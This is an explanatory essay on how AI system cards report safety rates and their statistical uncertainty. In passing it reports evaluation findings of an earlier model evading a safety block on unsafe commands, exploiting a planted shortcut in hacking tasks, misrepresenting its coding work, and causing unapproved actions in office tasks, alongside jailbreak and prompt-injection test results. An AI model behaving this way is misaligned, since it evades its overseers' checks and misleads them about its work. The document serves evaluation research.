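# Uncertainty reporting for safety metrics in AI model release documents

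## What safety rates do release documents give, and what would an interval add?

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a document that describes the model and reports test results, including safety rates. A safety rate is the share of test prompts (the messages testers send to the model) on which the model behaved in a way the test counts as safe, such as refusing to help with a crime. Uncertainty reporting means stating how much that rate could have varied by chance. Many release documents omit this for some or all of their safety rates. They often print the previous model's rate alongside, so readers see two percentages and the difference between them with no stated uncertainty.

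Release documents are called model cards or system cards. Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard* distinguishes a model card, which describes the model itself, from a system card, which describes the system in which the developer deploys it. According to Fakier, the first system card may have been the one for DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, in 2022. OpenAI issued one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic adopted the practice. People use the two terms loosely, and "release document" covers both.

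The developer writes the release document and runs most of the tests in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. The card came out on September 1, 2026, and the next version followed on November 9 with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

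Developers themselves rely on safety test results. Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that such tests inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it and what the next round of safety training should focus on. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card format for a wider outside readership that includes software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model, who might use a card to pursue remedies. Few of these readers can rerun the tests.

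### How a test becomes a percentage

The choice of prompts determines what a safety rate measures. Anthropic's basic harmlessness test uses harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on conversations that resemble challenging examples from real use. These were built around cases that OpenAI's existing models were not yet handling well, so OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

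The model then replies to one message in a single-turn test, or converses with a simulated user in a multi-turn test. At Anthropic, an older Claude model plays this user, following a specification of the user's persona, objectives and tactics written by policy experts. One new set of tests, on influence operations, has sixteen scenarios, with ten conversations generated from each. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and an unsafe answer on the next.

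A grader marks each answer. OpenAI uses an automatic one, which it calls an autograder, to check, among other things, that the model did not produce unsafe output. The safety rate depends a good deal on how strict the grader is. Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as deliberately conservative. In one scenario, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for an injection but then gave specific details on how to make injecting safer. The grader flagged many answers of this type for their procedural detail, even though they discouraged drug use.

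The rate is the number of passes divided by the number of graded answers, and it applies only to the model configuration tested. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests without a system prompt (instructions a developer places before the user's message) and to 99.53% with the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site.

Both of those are harmlessness rates, the share of answers that did not facilitate the requested harm, whether the model declined or steered the user towards something safe. Anthropic's table lists the 94.67% alongside 97.09% for the earlier Mythos 5. A refusal rate is narrower because it counts only the requests that the model turned down. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests use prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden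 help with hacking.

A model could get a perfect score on either measure by refusing everything, so developers also test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, where a lower rate is better. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of benign requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 1.54% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Honesty rates are harder to define because a model can mislead someone in several ways. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has separate tests for factual questions and for questions that rest on a false premise. On factual questions, a tester can count correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, where the model says it doesn't know. These need not improve together. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on factual questions without letting it look anything up, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect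 answers. Its net score was slightly lower, by an amount that Anthropic describes as within error bars.

### How far chance can move a rate

A rate printed alone is a point estimate, a single number with no statement of its uncertainty. The rate is still uncertain, because another set of prompts of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different one. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats the test set as one draw from a "question universe" containing every prompt the testers could have used. Testers want to know the model's average over the whole universe, but they can measure only its average over the draw. The difference is sampling error, which comes partly from which prompts happened to be in the set and partly from which answers the model happened to generate.

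The standard error is the typical amount by which the estimate would vary if the testers repeated the test on fresh samples. For a pass-or-fail test it takes very little algebra. Score each prompt 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and let *p* be the true unsafe rate. A score then lies 1 − *p* from the average with probability *p*, and *p* from the average with probability 1 − *p*. The variance, meaning the average squared distance, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent prompts divides the variance by *n*, and taking the square root returns it to the scale of the rate:

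standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Because the true *p* is unknown, the formula uses the observed rate. It gives the same result for the safe rate as for the unsafe one. With one answer per prompt, it also accounts for both sources of sampling error, because the variance of a single score is *p*(1 − *p*) regardless of how much comes from the prompts and how much from the model's randomness. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, which isn't true of ten conversations generated from one scenario.

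A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. The multiplier is 1.96 because the averages of large samples approximately follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and 95% of that distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% means that if testers repeatedly drew new prompts and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

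Suppose a model gives 5 unsafe answers on 500 harmful prompts, and the developer prints "99% safe". The unsafe rate is 0.01, so the arithmetic is:

- variance of one score: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099
- standard error: √(0.0099 / 500) ≈ 0.00445, or 0.45 percentage points
- 95% margin: 1.96 × 0.445 ≈ 0.87 percentage points
- 95% interval: about 98.1% to 99.9% safe

The interval for the safe rate, about 98.13% to 99.87%, spans less than two percentage points. The corresponding unsafe rate runs from about 0.13% to 1.87%, a fourteenfold range from one unsafe answer in roughly 780 harmful requests to one in 53. A company expecting a million such requests would plan for between 1,300 and 18,700 unsafe answers, whereas "99% safe" alone would give it only the single estimate of 10,000.

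Adding prompts narrows the margin slowly, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*. If the developer had used 2,000 prompts, four times as many, and found 20 unsafe answers, the rate would still be 99% and the margin would fall by half, to 0.44 points.

The simple formula is least reliable for rates close to 0% or 100%, where safety rates tend to be. If a model gives 500 answers with no failures, the formula returns a standard error of zero, even though the true failure rate could be above zero. Even with five failures, the symmetrical interval is only approximate, and methods designed for rare events shift it somewhat towards higher failure rates.

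### What the model card proposal asked for

The people who designed these documents had already considered uncertainty. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented the model card at a conference in January 2019 as a record of one to two pages. Under the heading "Approaches to uncertainty and variability", they asked developers to explain how they calculated each measure, and gave standard deviation, variance and confidence intervals as examples of what to include. They also asked how developers arrived at those values, for instance by averaging five runs. They wanted results reported with confidence intervals "when possible", and with some display of variation such as error bars.

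Mitchell and colleagues were mainly concerned with fairness between groups of people, so they wanted model cards to break results down by characteristics such as age and sex, and by combinations of them. They thought this made confidence intervals especially important. Each subgroup has its own, smaller *n*, which widens the interval under the formula above. Safety rates for single topics have the same problem. Anthropic gives Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate on claude.ai as 0.34% with a margin of 0.06 points across all policy areas, but for child safety alone the rate is 0.17% with an equally large margin of 0.17 points.

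The proposal came with two sample cards. The first, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, included 95% confidence intervals from bootstrap resampling, in which a computer repeatedly redraws the test set from its own examples and records how much the result varies. The second compared the original and fifth versions of a classifier for toxic comments. It showed that the original had performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and Mitchell and colleagues used it to argue that developers should update the card with every release. This second card is more like a modern table comparing an old model with a new one, but the description of its metrics mentions no interval, and it includes no stated method for telling a change from noise.

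Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever creates it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading presentation of results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that applied a common reporting format to 101,843 results from 5,816 models, supports their doubt. It begins with the complaint that developers and others still report results inconsistently and that readers cannot reliably compare them across sources.

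### How safe, or safer than before?

A reader may want to know how safe a model is, or whether it is safer than the last one. An interval can help answer either question, but only if it is the right interval for that question.

The relevant interval for judging a model's level of safety is the one around its single rate, and usually the worse end matters most. A hospital might accept a chatbot only if it fails on fewer than 1.5% of prompts like those in the test. The model with 5 failures in 500 appears to qualify at 1%, but its interval reaches 1.87%, so the test has not shown that its failure rate is below the hospital's limit.

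When two versions of a model are compared, the uncertainty that matters is that of the difference between their scores. Developers tend to put this comparison in their summaries, and Anthropic states that "safer than its predecessor" means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Fable 5.1's results show why the margins are worth printing. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time and Mythos 5 did so 54% of the time. This six-point difference is smaller than the 14-point margin that Anthropic prints beside each figure, and Anthropic describes the two models' overall performance in this area as comparable.

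The margins can also show that a decline deserves attention. Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Claude Opus 5 on single-turn harmful requests, which is more than the two printed margins, 0.73 and 0.16 points, combined. This comparison is a rough check, since the difference between two scores has its own standard error, which is typically smaller when both models answer the same prompts.

Errors other than chance also affect the two readers differently. An overly strict grader lowers a model's measured rate, and an interval from the formula above would not reveal this. The error misleads a reader who wants to know how safe the model is. For a reader comparing it with an older model, much of the distortion may cancel out if the same grader scored both. OpenAI says it includes scores for earlier models to help show relative performance.

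Shared prompts do not guarantee a fair comparison, however. For one jailbreak test, OpenAI used prompts written by attacking models that were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra's predecessors did worse on these prompts, which OpenAI says is expected given how the prompts were designed. The 95% confidence intervals OpenAI reports for this test indicate how far the rates might shift with another sample of similar prompts, but that sample would be just as biased against the older models.

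## Which developers print uncertainty with their safety rates, and in what form?

Anthropic and OpenAI both print some uncertainty with their safety rates, but in different forms. Anthropic puts a plus-or-minus figure beside the harmless-answer and over-refusal rates in its main tables, and was already doing so in May 2025. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for one jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra. For several other tests it says only whether a change was statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would often produce, and elsewhere it gives the rate alone. Google, Meta and xAI may report uncertainty differently.

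| Document and test | Prompts and answers per prompt | Uncertainty shown | Earlier model | Wording of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025: harmless answers | "Tens of thousands" of prompts per model, in multiple languages and two thinking modes | ± figure with no label | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | "performed similarly" |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026: harmless answers | 16 policy areas, seven languages | ± figure | Claude Mythos 5 | Comparable overall, for conversations on suicide and self-harm |
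| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, August 2026: disallowed content | No count | No interval; a verdict on significance in the text | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | "performs comparably" |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: static jailbreaks | Fixed set, half of it from an attacking model not used in training | 95% confidence intervals, labelled | GPT-5.5 Thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol | Higher refusal rates, on prompts designed to beat the older models |
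| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: harmful side effects in office tasks | No count | None | GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol | "fewer unintended outcomes" |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: outside test of prompt injection | 1,810 attacks, 15 attempts per scenario | No interval in the text | GPT-5.6 Sol | "improved robustness" |

### Anthropic's plus-or-minus figures

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gives Opus 4's rate of harmless answers as 98.43% (± 0.30%) but doesn't say beside the table what the ± means. The 95% interval is about 97.8% to 99.0% if the ± is a standard error, or 98.1% to 98.7% if it is the 95% margin. The narrower interval seems more likely, because Anthropic refers below the table to a "margin of error", which pollsters normally use for the 95% margin.

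The size of the printed margin gives some idea of how Anthropic calculated it. The margin is nearly twice the 0.17 points that the simple 95% formula for independent prompts gives at a rate of 98.43% on 20,000 prompts. Anthropic ran the test in multiple languages, with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. A model that mishandles a request in one language or mode will often mishandle it in another, so the answers probably carry less information than the same number of independent answers would.

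The two thinking modes allow a partial check of this. Opus 4 scored 97.92% (± 0.40%) in standard mode and 98.94% (± 0.26%) in extended mode, and the overall rate is the plain average of the two. If chance errors in the two modes were unrelated, the margin of the average would be

½ × √(0.40² + 0.26²) ≈ 0.24 points.

If the two modes' errors always moved together, the margin on their average would be (0.40 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.33 points. Anthropic prints 0.30, which is between that value and the margin for independent errors, as are the margins in the table's other three rows. Anthropic therefore seems to have allowed for the overlap between the modes. If 0.30 points is a 95% margin, the test's effective sample size is about 6,600, meaning that its related prompts carry as much information as about 6,600 independent ones.

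A symmetrical margin can include impossible values when a rate is near zero. In the card, Anthropic gives an over-refusal rate of 0.02% (± 0.05%) for Opus 4 in extended mode, which puts the lower end of the range at −0.03%.

Anthropic uses these margins loosely when it describes changes. It reports a "slightly higher" rate of harmful answers for Opus 4 than for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 98.96% (± 0.22%), and attributes part of the difference to Opus 4's greater ability in biology. With extra safeguards, Opus 4 scored 98.76%, which Anthropic calls well within the older model's margin of error. The table has no interval for the difference, so readers have to approximate one from the two separate margins.

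Sixteen months later, Anthropic was still printing margins for Fable 5.1, ranging from a fraction of a point to 14 points. Even readers who don't know the number of prompts can use these margins to tell which rates are precise and which are rough.

### OpenAI's verdicts in words

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update to two of ChatGPT's models, has a main safety table that gives the share of answers that were "not_unsafe" for six models or versions across eight kinds of disallowed content. The table gives these shares to three decimal places, without margins of error or prompt counts. In the text, OpenAI writes that the larger of the two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, performs comparably to the previous default model, "i.e., no statistically significant difference", except on gore and sexual content.

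Many readers could not work out from the table alone which declines OpenAI considers statistically significant. Sol's score for extremism fell from 0.943 to 0.906, which OpenAI treats as compatible with chance. Its score for gore fell from 0.827 to 0.765 and its score for sexual content from 0.970 to 0.914, and OpenAI names both as exceptions. But OpenAI doesn't name the test or threshold it used, so readers cannot tell how close the fall on extremism came to significance. A finding of "no statistically significant difference" also doesn't mean that two rates are the same, because a small test will often miss a real decline.

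The wording also varies within the card. On a test with images, OpenAI says that the smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, has a minor regression on extremism "which has low statistical significance". The score fell from 0.982 to 0.930. The phrase could mean that the result missed the significance threshold or only just passed it. On long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI reports a statistically significant regression for Sol, from 0.967 to 0.901. It also claims significance for a cut of roughly 60% in Sol's rate of factual errors. So in August OpenAI used the language of significance for more than explaining away bad results.

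The card for GPT-6 Astra, a month later, is less consistent. OpenAI writes that Astra's results on images generally improved on those of GPT-5.6 Sol and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". It reports a test result for the one decline but not for the gains. The opening summary describes Astra as "significantly more robust" than its predecessors and "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", where "significantly" may mean only "a lot". Readers cannot tell which of these claims rest on a statistical test.

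The Astra card's clearest example of good practice is its static jailbreak test, which is reported with labelled intervals. OpenAI's October update card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on multi-turn jailbreaks but no separate section for the static test.

Multi-turn jailbreak tests need intervals at least as much, because their scoring magnifies small errors. OpenAI gives the attacker several attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. If the model resists each attempt independently with probability *s*, its score over *n* attempts is *sⁿ*. At 50 attempts, a model with *s* = 0.99 scores 0.605 and one with *s* = 0.985 scores 0.470, so an error of half a point in *s* becomes an error of more than 13 points in the score. In August, OpenAI warns that it expects higher variance when the attacker has more attempts, and calls the results "directional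 rather than definitive". The warning is fair, but readers still don't know how large the variance is.

### Which earlier model is the baseline?

An interval for a change also depends on the baseline. The August card's main safety table includes three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, and the choice of baseline can turn a gain into a loss. On gore, Sol's score of 0.765 is a gain of 16 points over the original version's 0.604 but a loss of six points from the June update. In simulated conversations about self-harm, Sol's 0.901 is also above the original's 0.839 and below the June version's 0.967.

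OpenAI used the June update, the version that users were about to lose, as its baseline, and so reported declines that the older baseline would have hidden. It did not do this throughout the card. It measures Sol's gains on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, from the original GPT-5.5 Instant, and its table for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) stops at the May version.

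An older model's score in a new OpenAI system card may not match the score in that model's own card. OpenAI takes comparison values from the latest version of each earlier model, and it warns that scores from previous cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and test sets change. Rerunning the old model on the new test is sound practice, but it means that readers cannot build a longer record, or estimate the ordinary variation between runs, by collecting figures from successive cards. OpenAI published these cards about monthly in late 2026, on August 6, September 3, October 7 and November 17, the last being the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

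Relative changes make the baseline even harder to see. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model and states that the update reduced responses falling short of the desired behaviour "by 65-80%". OpenAI does not present this range as a confidence interval. A 65% cut could take a failure rate from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the two cases would require very different numbers of prompts to establish.

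The practice continues in 2026. In discussing two honesty tests, OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misrepresenting its work on coding tasks exceeds Astra's "by 4x", and that its rate of failing to admit that a search tool was missing exceeds Astra's "by 10x". A tenfold ratio could come from a thousand failures against a hundred or from ten against one, and chance could easily account for a good part of the difference in the second case.

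### Working back to the number of prompts

If a developer reports a rate to enough decimal places but omits the count, a reader can sometimes work out the count, because a small test can produce only certain rates.

The extremism row in OpenAI's August card has six scores but only three different values: 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906. The smallest test that can produce all three has 53 answers, with three, four and five failures:

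- 50 / 53 = 0.943
- 49 / 53 = 0.925
- 48 / 53 = 0.906

The next sizes that fit are 106 and 159, which would arise if the model answered each of 53 prompts two or three times. These estimates assume that every answer counted equally and that all six models were given the same test. If the test had 53 answers, the fall from 0.943 to 0.906 represents two more failures, which would explain why OpenAI did not call it significant. Similarly, the hate row's scores of 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965 fit a test with 57 answers and zero, one or two failures.

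A reader who saw only the three decimal places would not expect counts this low. With 53 answers, one failure changes the score by almost two percentage points, so the third decimal gives no information about the model's safety.

OpenAI writes of its whole group of tests for users under 18 that "no statistically significant differences were observed", but this is hard to reconcile with the eating disorder scores. Sol scored 0.808 and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.635, a difference of 17 points. The original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.637, which helps to estimate the number of prompts, *n*. Two different fractions with the same denominator *n* must differ by at least 1/*n*, and rates that round to 0.635 and 0.637 differ by at most 0.003. So if the models answered equal numbers of prompts, *n* must be at least 334. For 334 independent answers per model, a 17-point difference is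 about five standard errors.

OpenAI's statement could still be right. The 334 or more answers might come from a small number of prompts, each answered many times, or the number of graded answers might differ between models. OpenAI may also have used an unusually strict test. Its statement may instead be too broad, since OpenAI describes "gains" on age-restricted goods and sexual content in the same paragraph. OpenAI could have settled the question by reporting the number of prompts, the answers per prompt and the test.

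A very high score implies a minimum number of test queries. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions. If the score is not a rounded 100%, there was at least one failure, and a single failure rounds to 0.01% only in a test with more than about 6,600 queries. Some of OpenAI's tests are evidently very large and others very small, but their rates look equally precise when printed without uncertainty.

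### Capability scores, health scores and safety scores

Some capability scores also lack margins of error. The comparison table on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of paid freelance projects, and 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, without a margin on either. Anthropic refers readers to the system card for its methods. Fable 5.1's harmlessness tables include more uncertainty information with their safety rates than the product page does with its headline capability scores.

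OpenAI's treatment of health falls between the two, since HealthBench measures both how useful and how safe a model's medical answers are. The table for Astra gives entries such as "64.7 (68.2, 3185)", which show the score adjusted for length, then the unadjusted score and the average number of characters in an answer. The parentheses could be mistaken for a confidence interval, but they don't contain one. OpenAI also lists Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol, which range from 4.2 points on the professional version of the test to none on another version, but doesn't say how large a gain chance could produce.

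The same card includes a chart of how often hidden instructions could take over an AI agent, as measured by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack. OpenAI uses shading to show the chance of at least one successful attack within one, ten or fifteen attempts. This could also mislead readers, because shading often marks a confidence band.

OpenAI reports Astra's results on office tasks without the number of runs, which makes rates near zero hard to interpret. The tests placed each model in realistic workplace software and recorded harmful side effects, such as leaked data or unapproved payments. Under the default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask, the overall rate was 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0% for Astra. Astra's reported rate was 0.0% for destructive actions, weakened security and circumvented restrictions. Sol's rate for circumvented restrictions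 was 0.2%, which implies more than 400 runs if each run counted once, but a reader can't tell whether Astra's zeros come from several hundred runs or many thousands.

Developers do report exact counts for small studies with human participants. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of an exercise on biological threats in which experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. Readers can compute an interval from these counts, and they can see from the sample size that it would be wide.

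### Numerators, denominators and dependence

Zeros are where the count matters most, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what a test with no failures is worth. Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, compares two hypotheses about a model: that it does harm at some elevated rate *p*₁, or at a lower and acceptable rate *p*₀. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For *n* independent prompts it is

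Λ = [ (1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀) ]ⁿ

If the ratio Λ is 1, the clean result is not evidence either way. The closer Λ is to 0, the more strongly the result favours the lower rate. A reader can update by multiplying the prior odds that the model is in the worse state by Λ.

If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a run of 138 prompts without a failure halves the odds of the elevated rate, and a run of 458 cuts them to a tenth. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a run of 520 prompts without a failure multiplies the odds by only 0.77, which is weak evidence. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size provide useful evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones. With 520 prompts and a suspected rate of 1%, a run without failures is stronger evidence than a single observed failure would be, by a factor of 1.4 on Kaur's scale.

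This applies to two of Astra's results. In one test, OpenAI recorded whether the tested model tried to get round a block that a second model had just placed on an unsafe command. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut in a set of very hard hacking problems. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI rightly cautions that a zero in such tests does not establish good behaviour in other settings, but that caution is about the kind of situation, not the number of runs. OpenAI's discussion of the results gives percentages without the number of runs, *n*, which is needed to calculate Λ.

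The formula also requires the prompts to be roughly independent. A reader therefore needs to know the number of failures, the number of answers, and which answers share a prompt, scenario or source. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one measured outcome with exact counts of both failures and answers, and none with information about which answers shared a prompt, scenario or source. Nine documents are too few to support a percentage for the industry, and Kaur has promised a fuller audit.

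Kaur's example from Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, shows why two exact numbers may not be enough. Testers flagged 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%). But they had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the published figures do not include how many of those were harmful. If one bad answer was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts could have produced between 4 and 20 harmful answers. The rate per answer would then be between 0.24% and 1.2%, a fivefold range even before allowing for chance.

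A company estimating how many harmful answers its customers will receive needs the rate per answer, since most people ask once. Someone worried about a determined attacker, who can retry a prompt until it produces a harmful answer, needs the rate per prompt. The right *n* for the interval around the rate per answer depends on how similar the model's five answers to each prompt are. If they were always alike, the sample would be equivalent to 328 independent answers, and if they were unrelated, it would be equivalent to 1,640. The simple margin is √5, or about 2.2, times as wide in the first case as in the second.

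Some of the 2026 documents do better than the nine that Kaur reviewed. For its outside test of Astra, OpenAI reports 1,810 attacks, 15 attempts per scenario, and an estimated success rate over those attempts of 8.5%, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not give the number of distinct scenarios. OpenAI's reporting on the simulation of its own coding traffic is less complete. The simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour, but OpenAI describes the prevalence only as very low. The reduction could therefore be from 43 flags to 20 or from 4,300 to 2,000.

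Anthropic discloses that the 160 conversations in Fable 5.1's influence-operations test come in groups of ten, with one group per scenario. The effective sample size could be as low as 16 if the conversations within each scenario always turned out alike, and it approaches 160 only if their outcomes are no more alike than those of conversations from different scenarios.

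## What do outside critics object to, and what is the defence?

Outside critics object that many safety rates have no interval, and that some error bars make results look more certain than they are. Both objections concern noise. Critics also object that developers draw conclusions their tests cannot support. Intervals cannot resolve this objection, because it concerns validity, meaning whether a test measures what the claim is about. The main defence of omitting intervals is that a rate on a fixed set of prompts is an exact count, so it has no uncertainty to report.

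### Missing intervals

*Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations*, a March 2025 post in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, states the first complaint most plainly. Its author, an economist, writes that system cards in general "still lack uncertainty intervals or measures of robustness". The author considers a single number inadequate, especially for extreme and unlikely outcomes such as a model gaining autonomy, because language models give variable answers and the dangers being tested are hard to measure.

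The post doesn't count how many cards lack intervals, and its criticism has held up better for some developers than for others. Two months after the post, Anthropic was printing margins of error beside its harmlessness rates, while OpenAI still printed many rates without them in late 2026. Google's practice seems to vary too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which checks three developers' reports against a list of reporting criteria, credits the Gemini 2.5 Pro report with labelled confidence intervals in its discussion of a virology test. But that report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, including those it met only in part.

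The autonomy example also requires more than an interval can provide, because an interval around a test score doesn't give the probability that a model will escape human control.

Critics often support the complaint with a figure of 16% from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The paper narrowed 46,114 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. A team of 29 experts answered a set of questions about each article and found that 16.0% of them, or about 71, used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. People sometimes shorten this to 16% running any statistical test, but the original category also includes papers that report error bars without a test.

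The 16% figure describes academic papers published up to 2024, only 8.1% of which were about alignment, so it is evidence of a habit in the research field, not a measurement of system cards. The coding was also imperfect, with average agreement of 0.52 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) on 46 papers that two people reviewed. The differences reported in the other 84% of papers were not necessarily noise, since a large difference on a large test is real even without a published interval. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, repeats the 16% finding and concludes that benchmark scores remain useful evidence but need careful interpretation.

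Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable test set-ups can at times make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. They describe all three as sources of noise, but an ordinary confidence interval would reflect only the uncertainty from small datasets.

### Error bars that look too short

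Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, objects to the common practice of drawing error bars one standard error either side of the score. For a large test, such a bar captures the true value about 68% of the time, but Arawjo argues that readers treat it as close to certain. A 95% interval is nearly twice as long, so the shorter bar makes the uncertainty look about half its size. In Arawjo's opening example, GPT-5.5 seems to be the clear winner because its bar overlaps no other, but it does overlap when the bars show 95% intervals.

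When two models' scores have equal standard errors and unrelated chance errors, the standard error of the difference is √2, or about 1.41, times that of either score. The *p*-value below is the probability that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large by chance.

| What a reader sees | Gap between scores, in standard errors of one score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bars of one standard error just touch | 2.00 | 0.16 |
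| No visual sign: the usual 5% threshold | 2.77 | 0.05 |
| 95% interval bars just touch | 3.92 | 0.006 |

A small gap between one-standard-error bars is often noise. Dismissing every difference where 95% bars overlap will miss some real ones, as Arawjo acknowledges, but Arawjo thinks the extra caution is warranted because benchmarks are imperfect measures anyway. That caution makes sense when a developer claims an improvement, but when the new model looks worse, it makes a real decline in safety easier to dismiss.

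Missing labels make the problem worse. According to Arawjo, the data and evaluation company Scale AI prints its averages with an unexplained ±, which it calls only a "range". The research group Epoch AI labels its bars as standard errors, but only in two views of its interactive chart. Google DeepMind gives ± standard errors for a mathematics system. Arawjo found one report that drew 95% intervals, from the evaluator METR, but the bars were so faint they were hard to see. These examples mostly concern capability scores. The ± figures in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 card also lack labels, but they are probably 95% margins, so they may not be too short.

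Some researchers at AI developers favour printing the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind Anthropic's post on evaluation statistics, suggests putting it in parentheses beneath each score, as researchers in other sciences do. Arawjo accepts this in a table, since a reader can calculate the interval from it, and objects only to drawing it as a bar. On small tests, even a bar extending two standard errors either side of the score may be too short. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual large-sample formula suits benchmarks with thousands of examples but fails on much smaller ones.

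Arawjo would go further and replace the hard-edged bar with a gradient. The idea comes from a 2014 study by Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher, which found that error bars on bar charts encourage two misreadings. People think values inside the coloured bar are more likely than values just above it, and they treat every value within the error bar as possible and every value outside it as ruled out. In Arawjo's version, which he also calls a "smudge plot", the 95% interval is solid and the colour fades beyond it, to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and 2% at the edge of the 99.9% interval.

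For a model that gave 450 safe answers to 500 independent prompts, the solid part would run from about 87.4% to 92.6%. The colour would fade to 20% at 86.5% and 93.5%, and almost vanish at 85.6% and 94.4%. This looks like an improvement for charts, but developers report many of their safety rates in tables, where a labelled interval would be more useful.

### Conclusions that go beyond the test

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objects that companies don't explain how their test scores support their conclusions about safety. Narrower uncertainty intervals would not fix this. The tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so a high score suggests greater risk. OpenAI reported that its model o3 matched or substantially beat a human expert baseline on three of four biology tests and did well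 on the fourth. It still concluded that the model was below its threshold for high risk, without explaining which result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human comparison.

Stein-Perlman also argues that developers often fail to draw out what a model can do. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks where METR had earlier scored the same model at 0.51, though Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. When other researchers reran some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Sampling error on a test of reasonable size is much smaller than these differences.

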